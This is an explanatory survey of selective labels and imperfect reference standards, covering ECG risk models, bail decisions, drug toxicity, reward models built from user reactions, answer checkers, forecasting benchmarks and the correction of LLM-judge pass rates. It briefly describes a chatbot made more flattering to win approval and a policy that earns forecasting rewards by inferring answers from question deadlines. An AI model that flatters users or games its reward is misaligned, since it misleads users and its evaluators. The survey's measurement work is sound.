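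When the trace is alarming, doctors test most patients, say 95% of those with hidden disease and 80% of those without it. Hidden disease then affects only 12% of the tested patients and 2.7% of the untested ones. Suppose also that visible disease affects 5% of the remaining patients with a quiet trace and 30% of those with an alarming one.

| Share with either kind of disease | Quiet trace | Alarming trace |
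|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 14.5% | 37% |
| Tested patients | 50% | 38% |
| Untested patients | 7% | 32% |

A model that perfectly estimates risk among tested patients will rank the quiet trace as more dangerous than the alarming one. But among untested patients, for whom a warning would be most useful, those with the alarming trace have more than four times the risk of those with the quiet one.

Schubert and colleagues simulated this mechanism. The simulated doctors acted on a clinical sign that was missing from the model's inputs. The sign was present in 90% of patients with hidden disease and 10% of the others. Hidden disease made up 70% of all cases. The risk scores were ideal ones calculated from the known probabilities, so estimation error played no part. They report the AUROC (another name for the AUC). A value below 0.5 means that the scores put patients in the wrong order more often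 than not.

When doctors tested at random, the scores ranked untested patients better than chance. As testing became more selective, the AUROC fell. It dropped below 0.5 a little past the halfway point between random and fully selective testing, and reached 0.38 when testing was fully selective. With fully selective testing, the ranking was worse than chance only when hidden disease made up at least 35 to 40% of cases. A score for visible disease alone was better than chance throughout.

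Weighting helped only if the weights accounted for the unseen sign. Weights calculated from the model's own input left the AUROC at 0.378, the same as without weights. These weights are the same for everyone with the same trace, so they can't change the share of ill people at any given trace. Weights based on the true testing probabilities raised the AUROC to 0.638, but a hospital could calculate them only if it had recorded what its doctors saw. Training on visible disease alone also gave 0.638 without weights, but it requires labels that separate the two kinds of disease.

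Schubert and colleagues ran the real test on records from an American emergency department. They trained three existing electrocardiogram models on patients from 2,437 visits that led to catheterization, then applied them to 65,854 visits that led to neither catheterization nor a stress test. Nobody knows which of the untested patients had a blocked artery, so the researchers compared the models' scores with major adverse cardiovascular events in the next 30 days, because undetected disease can cause them.

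They also trained models for individual diagnoses on the records of 18,909 patients in Chongqing, all of whom had an angiogram, and applied these models to the same American patients. Acute coronary syndrome covers heart attacks and unstable angina. Doctors distinguish heart attacks with ST elevation, a characteristic change on the electrocardiogram, from those without it.

| Training label | AUROC for stent or bypass, catheterized patients | AUROC for adverse events, untested patients |
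|---|---|---|
| Stent or bypass (three models) | 0.740 to 0.770 | 0.381 to 0.478 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.517 |
| Heart attack with a blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with ST elevation | 0.638 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without ST elevation | 0.626 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 |

The three models that did best on catheterized patients ranked untested patients worse than chance. An AUROC of 0.381 means that in about 62% of pairs, the patient who later had an adverse event had a lower score than the one who didn't. The models for heart attacks did worse on catheterized patients but much better on untested ones.

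The model for unstable angina ranked untested patients badly. Of the tenth with the lowest scores, 34.3% had an adverse event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest scores. The model for any acute coronary syndrome seems to have learned both patterns, since the patients with its highest and lowest scores had the most events. Unstable angina accounted for about 70% of that model's positive training cases.

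These results fit the theory well, but adverse events are an imperfect measure of missed disease. Many missed cases don't lead to an event within 30 days, and many events have other causes. Patients died within 30 days of 4.6% of the untested visits, close to the 5.4% for catheterized ones, so the untested group probably included many people who were gravely ill with something else. The change of outcome also seems to account for part of the reversal, because the unstable angina model already had an AUROC of only 0.402 among catheterized patients when evaluated on adverse events instead of stents and bypasses.

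Schubert and colleagues recommend choosing a label that the model's input can reveal, such as an acute blockage for an electrocardiogram model. A model that also predicts unstable angina probably needs symptoms and blood tests as inputs. They also recommend checking a model on people whom doctors didn't test, even if only an indirect outcome is available for them.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

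*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) introduced contraction, a method that works around unrecorded information by using differences between decision-makers. Its main example is bail. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and only released defendants can miss their court date.

Suppose two judges each hear 100 similar cases. The lenient one releases 90 defendants and the strict one 80. To compare a model with the strict judge, a researcher takes the 90 people the lenient judge released and removes the ten with the highest risk scores from the model. The researcher then compares how many of the remaining 80 missed their court date with how many of the strict judge's 80 did. Everyone in both groups was released, so their outcomes are known and the researcher doesn't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done.

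*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied this reasoning to 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Within a given courthouse and period, chance essentially determined which judge a defendant saw. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The stricter judges jailed 13.0 percentage points more on average, and their defendants' rate of failing to appear was 18.7% lower. Jailing defendants in order of the model's predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction by jailing 6.3 points more, or a 32.9% reduction by jailing the full 13.0 points more.

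Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the model's AUC of 0.707 among released defendants does not show whether it could improve on judges' decisions. Even a model with a very high AUC could not do so if judges already ranked defendants perfectly, whereas a weak model could if judges released people at random.

The method assumes that lenient and strict judges are equally good at using information that the records lack. If the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting dangerous defendants the model would miss, the people they released would be safer than their records suggest, and the model would look better than it is. Kleinberg and colleagues present evidence against this. But they also make a larger estimate, that using the model for all decisions could cut failures to appear by about a quarter without more jailing. This estimate also requires outcomes for people whom the judges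 jailed. They filled these in from released defendants with similar records, which brings back the missing-at-random assumption. They found qualitatively similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges could see.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) formalizes the idea by treating the assignment of cases to decision-makers as an instrument, a variable that affects who is selected but has no other connection with the outcome. In medicine, this gives bounds on disease rates. Suppose one doctor tests 80% of her patients, and 15% of all her patients test positive. The disease rate among her patients is then between 15% and 35%, depending on how many of the untested 20% are ill. If a colleague tests 40% of his patients and 10% of all his patients test positive, the rate among his patients is between 10% and 70%. If chance decides which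 doctor a patient sees, both groups have the same underlying rate, so the first doctor's narrower range applies to the colleague's patients too. The approach doesn't narrow the range in a hospital where all doctors follow the same testing rule.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling in missing labels where experts consistently agree. If every doctor would decline to test a certain kind of patient, the developer labels those patients healthy. This should be safer than counting all untested patients as healthy, because it excludes cases on which doctors disagree. It still fails if all the doctors share a mistake, such as overlooking heart disease in women. De-Arteaga and colleagues also propose using the method to check whether a model trained on such data is likely to be unreliable or discriminatory.

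Chang and Wiens replace missing labels with probabilities. Their method trains one model to predict disease from the tested patients and another to predict who gets tested. Each tested patient keeps their actual result, and each untested patient receives the disease model's current estimate, such as 0.3, as a provisional label. The method then retrains the disease model on all the labels and repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

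The retraining step includes an extra term that lowers the estimated risk of untested patients, and lowers it most where testing was likely. This counteracts a bias in the original records, which make heavily tested groups look sicker than the rest. In simulations and in a sepsis task that combined real patient records with simulated testing decisions, the method narrowed the performance gap between groups without reducing the overall AUC.

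The method assumes that the recorded inputs include everything that drives the disease, and that doctors choose whom to test using only those inputs and the patient's group. Neither assumption holds in the electrocardiogram example, where doctors act on signs of a disease that the trace doesn't show. Because the first provisional labels come from a model trained on tested patients, they would probably contain the same reversed ranking. Chang and Wiens also acknowledge that their method can't learn about patients who have no chance of being tested.

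### What the data can settle without the missing outcomes

Selective labels usually leave a model's accuracy only partially identified, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would only narrow it to a range. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops methods for estimating such ranges when unrecorded factors affect both selection and the outcome. The width of the range depends on how much influence the analyst assumes those factors could have.

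Even a wide range of possible disease rates can be enough to answer a practical question. Suppose doctors test 90% of a certain kind of patient, and 20% of those tested are ill. Even if every untested patient is ill, the disease rate is only 28%. A model that classifies these patients as ill would therefore make fewer mistakes by classifying them as healthy, whatever the missing results are.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend this kind of reasoning to fairness. They consider two groups and call an algorithm efficient if no alternative could reduce errors in one group without increasing errors in the other or widening the gap in how often each group receives the decision. Their test checks whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make an existing algorithm efficient. If none would, they can construct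 a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The method could be useful to a regulator because it requires no assumption about how people were selected.

The result holds only when accuracy is measured as the share of wrong decisions and fairness as equal rates of receiving the decision. It also does not give an exact error rate for either algorithm. Liu and colleagues can determine the full set of efficient algorithms exactly only if outcomes are missing at random and every kind of person has some chance of an observed outcome.

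A hospital that wants to adopt a model from elsewhere has a further problem, because its patients may differ from those who supplied the labels. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) estimates the model's error in the new hospital before anyone uses it there, partly by giving each tested patient two weights that are multiplied together. If a certain kind of patient is twice as common in the new hospital as in the original, and the original hospital tested a quarter of such patients, each tested patient of that kind counts eight times (2 × 4). The estimate combines these weights with a model of how large the error is for each kind of patient.

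Ulichney and Coston state four assumptions:

- Among patients in the original hospital with the same recorded inputs, testing does not depend on the outcome.
- The same inputs imply the same risk in both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient in the original hospital had some chance of being tested.
- The new hospital has no kinds of patients that the original one lacked.

In experiments that included intensive-care records, their estimates were closer to the true error than those from methods that handle only selective testing or only a change in the patient population. But the first two assumptions can't be tested directly with the available data, and the electrocardiogram study shows how badly a model can fail when the first is false.

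### Cases that nobody tests

Drug discovery often violates the requirement that every kind of case has some chance of an observed outcome. Dunn and Beltran (2026), in *Beyond survivorship bias*, describe how chemists discard compounds early because of a suspicious structure, a reactive breakdown product or an expert's judgment. Companies then train toxicity models on archives of the compounds that survived. If a rule excluded a whole class of compounds from every definitive test, no weighting can recover the missing results, because the class has no tested members to weight.

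This mattered less while chemists avoided such compounds, but generative AI systems now propose them, and the safety model has to score them. The model's measured accuracy may not change, because its test data come from the same archive.

Labeling all the discarded compounds toxic wouldn't fix the problem either. Chemists also drop compounds because they can't synthesize them, because they are too weak, or for commercial reasons, and some old safety rules may have been wrong. Dunn and Beltran propose tracing why each class of compounds was dropped, then either collecting new evidence or limiting how much the model is allowed to decide. Their paper illustrates this framework with liver damage and heart rhythm disturbances but doesn't test whether using it makes drugs safer.

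A model can also create such gaps when its scores determine who gets tested next. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes this as a repeated process. For instance, a lender scores each applicant, accepts those above a threshold, sees whether they repay, and uses the results to choose the next model. The lender never sees whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it doesn't find out which of them the model scored too low.

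This can happen quickly in the two groups with a true disease rate of 20%. A model trained on records that count the untested as healthy estimates their risks at 16% and 8%. If the hospital then tests only patients with a predicted risk above 10%, nobody in the second group gets a test, and the group's recorded disease rate falls to zero. Leaving the untested out of the next round of training doesn't help, because the second group then disappears from the data. The hospital could avoid this by testing a small random sample of low-scoring patients, which would continue to provide some labels from the second group.

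## Which AI outputs receive a reward at all

Language models also learn from outcomes that exist for only some cases. Users react to only a few of a chatbot's answers, developers leave problems that a program can't check out of training, and forecasts of distant events have no outcome yet.

### Most answers get no reaction

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are good. Users give a thumbs up to 5% of the good answers (40) and a thumbs down to 10% of the bad ones (20). Approval is then 66.7% (40 of 60 votes), although 80% of the answers are good. The developer then makes the chatbot's style more flattering, which doubles the number of thumbs up but changes neither the number of thumbs down nor the quality of the answers. Approval rises to 80% (80 of 100 votes). This equals the true share of good answers only by coincidence, since tripling the number of thumbs up would have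 raised approval to 86%.

The arithmetic is the same as for the exercise test. The true odds of a good answer are 4 to 1, but users react to 5% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, so the odds among the votes are 2 to 1. The hospital, however, chose patients by a recorded test result, whereas these users react to the quality of the answer, which the developer doesn't know. The missing votes are therefore not missing at random. Inverse weighting would require the reaction rates for good and bad answers, which can't be estimated from the votes alone.

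Of the 940 answers without a vote, 760 (81%) are good. A developer who counted them all as failures, as some clinical models do with untested patients, would conclude that only 4% of all answers were good. Asking people to rate a random sample of the answers without a vote would give a much better estimate, but user feedback is supposed to avoid that cost.

### Learning from copied answers

In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train reward models on things users do in passing, such as copying an answer. They assume that users copy an answer only if they both like it and are inclined to act. Users often copy a good answer to a factual question, but they rarely copy a reply in casual conversation, even when they like it.

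Two existing families of methods each solve half of this problem. Positive-unlabelled learning uses confirmed positives and a pool of unknown cases, so it allows for liked answers that nobody copied. But it usually assumes that an uncopied answer is equally likely to have been liked in every kind of conversation. Methods that correct for who responds allow the reaction rate to vary, but they require explicit dislikes, which copying never provides.

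The combined method, ImplicitRM, trains two small networks on top of a fixed language model. One estimates *y*, the probability that the user likes the answer, and the other estimates *t*, the probability that the user would act. Bayes' rule then gives

P(liked | not copied) = *y*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *yt*)

If an answer has an 80% chance of being liked and users copy 90% of the answers they like, the chance falls to 29% when nobody copies it. If users copy 5% of the answers they like, it falls only to 79%. A user not copying the text is therefore strong evidence against an answer to a factual question but very weak evidence against a casual reply. The method uses these probabilities as provisional labels, updates both networks and repeats, much as Chang and Wiens do with untested patients.

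The method assumes that a copy always means approval, and that liking and acting are independent once the text is fixed. Wang and colleagues prove that it is unbiased if its estimated probabilities are correct, which is a strong assumption. The copy rate gives only the product of *y* and *t*. A rate of 40% could mean that users like 80% of such answers and act half the time, or that they like half and act 80% of the time. The equations also treat the two networks symmetrically, so they don't determine which network learns liking and which learns acting. For the flattering chatbot, copies alone couldn't show whether users liked the answers more or were just more inclined to copy them.

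Wang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with explicit ratings, hiding the ratings and simulating the copies. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that each reward model's predictions explain.

| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncopied answers counted as disliked | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Best competing method | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
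| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer treating silence as dislike, an assumption several older methods also avoid. It was largest when copies were rare. Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train chatbots. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests, a language-model judge classified 92.6% of one chatbot's responses as safe with ImplicitRM and 83.8% with the simplest reward model.

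The simulation seems to leave out the problem that motivated the second network. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the chance of acting depended only on whether the user liked the answer, and they then hid or revealed liked answers at random. Every liked answer in a dataset therefore had the same chance of a visible copy, whether it came from a factual question or a casual conversation. Freezing the second network lowered R² on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.787 to 0.646, but a wrong fixed reaction rate could cause that drop even if the true rate were the same everywhere.

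### Problems that a program can't check

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *TinyV* that developers often exclude from both training and evaluation the problems that are hard to check by rule, such as those whose answers contain ordinary language or complicated notation. Published error rates for verifiers then describe only the problems that are easy to check. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein similarly criticized diagnostic studies for including too narrow a range of patients.

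Error rates can be much higher outside that range. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rule-based checkers accepted on average 86 to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35 to 58% in general science. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) ran three rule-based checkers on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues assembled. The checkers accepted 10%, 39% and 68% of the correct answers. These rates are low partly because Xu and colleagues picked problems on which checkers tend to reject correct answers. Still, a developer could not have predicted them from the 10.4% false negative rate on MATH-500 alone.

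Xu and colleagues also measured what a model loses by training on easily checked problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on either 5,000 DeepScaleR problems with simple answers, such as plain numbers, or 5,000 Big-Math problems with answers that are harder to check. In one run, a small language model rechecked the answers that the rules had rejected.

| Training problems | Verifier | HardVerify-Math | MATH |
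|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Rules | 53.0% | 72.6% |
| Big-Math | Rules | 58.6% | 72.4% |
| Big-Math | Rules and small language model | 68.7% | 73.4% |

The scores on MATH, a standard benchmark, differ by only one point, so testing on MATH alone would not have shown the loss. The first two rows use the same verifier, which suggests that the choice of problems accounts for about 5.6 points. The difference was similar for a second model, at 6.8 points. Neither figure isolates the effect of checkability, because the two problem collections also differ in source and probably in difficulty. Half of HardVerify-Math also comes from Big-Math, though Xu and colleagues avoided training on the same problems.

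Tao and colleagues have a cleaner design because their easy-to-check, hard-to-check and mixed training sets all come from one collection. Their method, HERO, bases the main reward on rule-based checks and uses a reward model to rank answers within the passing and failing groups, so training can continue even when every answer to a problem fails. On hard-to-check test problems, one model scored 66.3 with HERO, 57.1 with the checks alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone.

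The reward model introduces another selection problem. Tao and colleagues point out that most reward models for mathematics learn from checkable problems, because those have labels. At its most lenient setting, the reward model they tested on HardVerify-Math accepted 92% of correct answers and 46% of wrong ones.

*Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) describes how developers also routinely filter out tasks that a model always or never solves, because they give GRPO no training signal. But whether a task counts as solved depends on the verifier. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the rule-based checker found no correct answer for about 50% of the problems, compared with 35% when language models reread the answers. Roughly 15% of the problems therefore looked impossible even though the policy had solved them at least once. Filtering them out would also remove the evidence that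 the checker was wrong.

*Golden Goose* (2026) brings back some excluded material by turning internet text that can't be checked automatically into multiple-choice questions. This added over 450,000 problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, about 13 times as many as an existing training collection contained. However, the format changes the task, because the model has to recognize a good answer rather than produce one, and with nine options a random guess succeeds one time in nine. Follow-up calls to patients who don't get an X-ray have a similar limitation, since they provide results for more cases, but those results don't mean the same thing as X-ray results.

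### Questions that can only resolve early one way

Forecasts can be scored without an answer key because the outcomes eventually become known. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to search the news and give probabilities for 1,028 events from Polymarket, a prediction market. The model forecast each event on several dates before it resolved. Training improved its Brier score, the squared distance between forecast and outcome, from 0.731 to 0.626 on new events (lower is better). Scoring several forecasts per event gets more training out of each outcome, but only events that have resolved can be used.

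Resolved questions can be a biased sample. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 questions about whether an event will happen within three years and 1,000 about whether one will happen within ten. Each event has a 30% chance of happening by its deadline, spread evenly over the period. After three years, 300 of the three-year questions have resolved as yes and 700 as no. Only 90 of the ten-year questions have resolved, all as yes, because a question can't resolve as no until its deadline. The resolved questions are therefore 36% yes (390 of 1,090), and a forecaster who correctly said 30% every time appears to have guessed too low. Counting the 910 open questions as no would make the share 19.5%, which is too low.

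Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, demonstrated this with a simulated perfect forecaster, who looked biased until every deadline had passed. Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved events from the forecasting site Metaculus. Only 35 had deadlines after data collection, but including them raised the frequency of yes outcomes for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

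The remedy is to keep only questions whose deadline has passed, even if this means discarding known outcomes. In the example, dropping the 90 early yeses restores the correct 30%. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) explains that sorting questions by how long they actually took to resolve doesn't work, because the fast group will contain the events that happened sooner than anyone could reasonably expect.

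A model that knows roughly when it is being tested can sometimes infer the answer to a question whose deadline has not yet passed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question appears in a test in 2025, the answer must be no. One dataset asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036 and included only questions that had resolved by January 2024, so the answer had to be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of that dataset and at least 10% of another needed no forecasting for this reason. A policy trained on such questions could earn rewards by learning to infer the answer from a distant deadline.

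Writing questions from old news adds a different bias, because newspapers mostly report what happened. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one such dataset. Some questions were also so specific that nobody would have asked them beforehand, such as whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

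Many developers avoid early resolution by asking about the near future. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) generates training questions that resolve three to seven days after the forecast. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) lists timely resolution among the qualities of a good question. Most of the 345 questions in the *WorldReasoner* (2026) benchmark resolved within a single three-month period. Short deadlines are reasonable, but they leave a model with no reward for forecasting years ahead, and weighting one-week questions differently cannot fill that gap.

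Market prices might allow training on questions that take a long time to resolve, since prices exist before the outcome is known. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better learning when the reward comes from prices in heavily traded markets instead of final outcomes. It used prices to reduce noise, because an event with a 30% chance either happens or doesn't. But a price is other people's forecast, so it is an imperfect reference standard, and this approach works only for questions that attract many traders.

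### Why targeted labels can be better for training

Labeling a random sample of the unverified cases is the safest way to measure accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report an apparent exception for training. In one study, obtaining labels for 20% of the problems prevented training from collapsing when those problems were targeted, but not when they were chosen at random.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* trained several small models on about 17,400 mathematics problems. The policy wrote eight answers to each problem. If the researchers had obtained the correct answer, it determined the reward. Otherwise, most of the methods treated the most common of the eight answers as correct. When the researchers obtained no correct answers, performance rose and then collapsed, because training reinforced wrong majority answers and made them more common. The table gives the largest model's average score on six benchmarks.

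| Problems with a true label | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 25.4% |
| None | 36.5% |
| Random 20% | 35.5% |
| 20% with the most divided votes | 36.9% |
| 20% with the least confident answers | 36.2% |
| 20% with the largest corrective advantage gap | 39.5% |
| 20% chosen by CARE | 43.6% |
| All | 44.6% |

Choosing problems with divided votes or unconfident answers is also a form of targeting, but it didn't prevent collapse either. Choosing by the corrective advantage gap did help. This gap measures how much the true label would change the eight advantages that GRPO uses. Suppose five answers agree on a wrong result, two are right and one is wrong in another way. Grading against the majority answer gives the five an advantage of +0.77 and the other three −1.29. Grading against the true answer gives the two right answers +1.73 and the other six −0.58. The gap is the square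 root of the summed squared differences between the two sets of advantages, here 5.3. It is 2.8 if the majority is wrong and none of the eight is right, and zero if the majority is right.

The "largest gap" row is not a practical method because calculating the gap requires the true answer. CARE instead estimates the gap before obtaining a label. One classifier predicts which majority answers are reliable, and CARE uses the most reliable ones as answer keys. A second classifier ranks the remaining problems by expected gap, and CARE obtains true answers for those at the top. The largest model trains on majority answers for 25% of the problems and true answers for 20%, and CARE drops the other 55%.

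Discarding the unlabelled problems matters, as does choosing which problems to label. *When Self-Belief Misleads* also reports that every selection rule, including random labelling, did better when training used only the labelled problems and ignored the majority votes. Gupta and Joshi's summary is accurate but omits that random labelling failed when the other 80% of problems kept their majority answers, right or wrong.

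Suppose the majority answer is wrong on 400 of 1,000 problems and the budget covers 200 labels. Labeling problems at random would correct about 80 wrong majorities and leave about 320, because the other 120 or so labels would go to problems where the majority was already right. Labeling only problems where the majority is wrong would correct 200 and still leave 200.

Those 120 confirmations are essential for measurement. Without them, a random sample couldn't show that the majority is right 60% of the time. An estimate from the perfectly targeted labels would be 0%, and weighting couldn't correct it, because problems with a correct majority had no chance of being labelled. A label is useful for training only if it changes the update, so a confirmation adds nothing there. The study could target its training labels without distorting its results because it measured performance on separate benchmarks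 with complete answer keys.

CARE still has a measurement problem. Its first classifier learns to predict when majority answers are reliable, but its training labels come mainly from problems where CARE had already classified the majority answer as unreliable. If it wrongly classifies a majority answer as reliable, CARE won't request the label that would reveal the mistake. Labeling a few randomly chosen problems would help here too.

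## When the reference standard makes mistakes of known size

The corrections for partial verification assume that the reference standard is right whenever someone applies it. But a pathologist can misread a biopsy, and an answer key can contain a wrong answer. If researchers know how often such mistakes happen, they can work out how far off a measured accuracy is and sometimes correct it.

The example again has 10,000 people, 1,000 of them ill, and an index test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. This time everyone gets the reference standard, but it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Its result is positive for 900 of the ill people and 450 of the 9,000 healthy ones. A researcher who trusts it counts 1,350 people as ill, although a third of them are healthy.

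Suppose the two tests err independently once the true status is fixed, an assumption that statisticians call conditional independence. The index test then comes out positive for 80% of the 900 and 10% of the 450, or 765 people. Its apparent sensitivity is 765/1,350, or 56.7%, instead of 80%. In general,

apparent sensitivity = PPV × sensitivity + (1 − PPV) × (1 − specificity)

apparent specificity = NPV × specificity + (1 − NPV) × (1 − sensitivity)

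where PPV and NPV are the predictive values of the reference standard, here 66.7% and 98.8%. The apparent specificity is 89.2%, close to the true 90%, because very few of the people whom the reference standard clears are ill.

Adding the two equations and subtracting 1 shows that the apparent J equals the true J times (PPV + NPV − 1). In the example, J falls from 0.70 to 0.46. Independent mistakes in a reference standard that is better than chance therefore always make a useful test look worse. The size of the effect depends on prevalence, because predictive values do. With the same two tests, the apparent sensitivity would be 76.3% if half the population were ill and 20.8% if only 1% were.

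### Shared mistakes

The bias can go the other way if the two tests make the same mistakes. The index test has 900 false positives, which could include all 450 of the reference standard's. The table varies this overlap and keeps the two tests' errors on ill people independent.

| False positives that both tests share | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 45 (independent errors) | 56.7% | 89.2% |
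| 360 | 80.0% | 92.8% |
| 450 (all of the reference standard's) | 86.7% | 93.9% |

Each test's error rates stay the same across rows, but the apparent sensitivity is correct at an overlap of 360 and too high beyond that. Knowing how often the reference standard errs is therefore not enough to predict even the direction of the bias. This is a particular concern when one language model grades another.

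### From a pass rate to an accuracy

A developer who uses a judge usually wants to know what share of a model's answers are correct. This share plays the part of prevalence, and the judge plays the part of an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for screening tests. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive it as follows. If θ is the model's true accuracy, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *t* its specificity, the judge's pass rate *p* is made up of correct answers that it accepts and wrong answers that it accepts:

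*p* = θ*s* + (1 − θ)(1 − *t*)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (*p* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 60% of a model's answers and has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. The model's true accuracy is then (0.60 − 0.30)/0.65, or 46.2%, where the denominator is the judge's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). Of 1,000 answers, about 462 are correct, and the judge accepts 438 of them. It also accepts 162 of the 538 wrong answers. If the judge's specificity on this model's answers is 60% instead, the true accuracy is (0.60 − 0.40)/0.55, or 36.4%.

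The same formula corrects the medical example when the errors are independent. Of the 1,700 people with a positive index test, 765, or 45%, test positive on the reference standard. The corrected share is (0.45 − 0.05)/0.85, or 47.1%, which matches the true 800 people. Among the 8,300 with a negative index test, the formula corrects 585 apparent cases to the true 200, giving a sensitivity of 80%. But if all 450 of the reference standard's false positives also test positive on the index test, the formula gives 1,276 ill people among the positives and −276 among the negatives, for a sensitivity of 128%. Researchers can also apply the formula to the rewards in RLVR, where the same assumptions matter.

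An uncorrected pass rate is right only if the judge's two kinds of error cancel out. For the judge in the example, they cancel when a model's true accuracy is 85.7%. The uncorrected rate overstates the accuracy of models below that level and understates the accuracy of models above it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether models recommend items that exist in a catalog, used a judge that made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. Because these errors partly cancelled, they moved the overall rate by only four percentage points.

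In that study, the correction was also unusable for one catalog, where the judge's specificity was estimated from three human labels and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The formula gives a negative rate whenever the uncorrected pass rate is lower than the judge's estimated false positive rate.

### A reading of zero

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic gate based on a language-model judge was supposed to flag bad conversations. Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in one batch of simulated conversations, of which the gate had caught two. Across batches, Zhang and colleagues estimated the gate's sensitivity, the share of real defects it flags, at roughly 18%.

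If such a gate flags 10% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 20% and no false positives, the true defect rate is 50%. In another batch, the gate flagged none of 100 conversations, while reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives zero if specificity is 100% and a negative number if it is lower. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reading of zero can't be corrected without independent human data.

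This is right for their gate, but a zero can be informative with a different gate. If a gate caught 20% of bad conversations, finding none in 100 would make a true defect rate much above 15% unlikely. Their gate's results had no connection to the judge's quality scores. It failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a hard-coded rule. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and the gate failed none of those 125. Its sensitivity to these defects was effectively zero, so J was zero too, and the formula could not give a usable estimate because it divides by J.

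The judge's scoring categories caused a separate problem because they covered only whether the agent understood the request, matched the brand's tone and personalized its replies. Of 114 notes about shopping carts or order confirmations, the judge filed 113 under brand tone. A single figure for the gate's sensitivity would have hidden that the judge often detected the defects.

### Noise from a weak judge

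Even with the right error rates on average, the correction magnifies random error. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, split its variance into three parts:

variance ≈ (1/J²) × [*p*(1 − *p*)/*M* + θ²*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁ + (1 − θ)²*t*(1 − *t*)/*n*₀]

*M* is the number of answers the judge has graded, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that people have labelled to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Halving J quadruples the variance if nothing inside the brackets changes, because of the factor 1/J².

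Suppose the judge in the example grades 10,000 answers and people label a random 200 of them, of which about 92 are correct and 108 wrong. The 95% interval for the model's accuracy is then 46.2% plus or minus 8.0 percentage points. About 81% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the judge's specificity and 3% from its verdicts on the 10,000 answers, so having the judge grade a million answers would hardly narrow the interval.

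The 200 human labels are a random sample of the model's answers. Without the judge, they give an interval of plus or minus 6.9 points. Using the judge makes the estimate worse, because the Rogan–Gladen formula uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates, not as direct evidence about the model.

### Combining verdicts with human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of the labels. Suppose people find that 94 of the 200 sampled answers are correct (47%), while the judge accepts 122 of the same 200 (61%). The judge's pass rate is 14 points too high on the sample, so PPI subtracts 14 points from the judge's overall pass rate of 60%, giving an estimate of 46%. PPI doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

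PPI++, a refinement of this method, starts from the 47% instead. The judge passed 61% of the sample but 60% of all answers, which suggests the sample was slightly easier than the full set. PPI++ therefore lowers the 47% by a fraction, λ, of that one-point difference. A λ of 1 gives ordinary PPI. With many more verdicts than labels, the best λ is roughly the share of passed answers that are correct minus the share of rejected answers that are correct. Here λ is 0.73 − 0.06 = 0.67, so the estimate is 46.3%. If the judge is no better than chance, the best λ is 0 and the estimate uses only the human labels.

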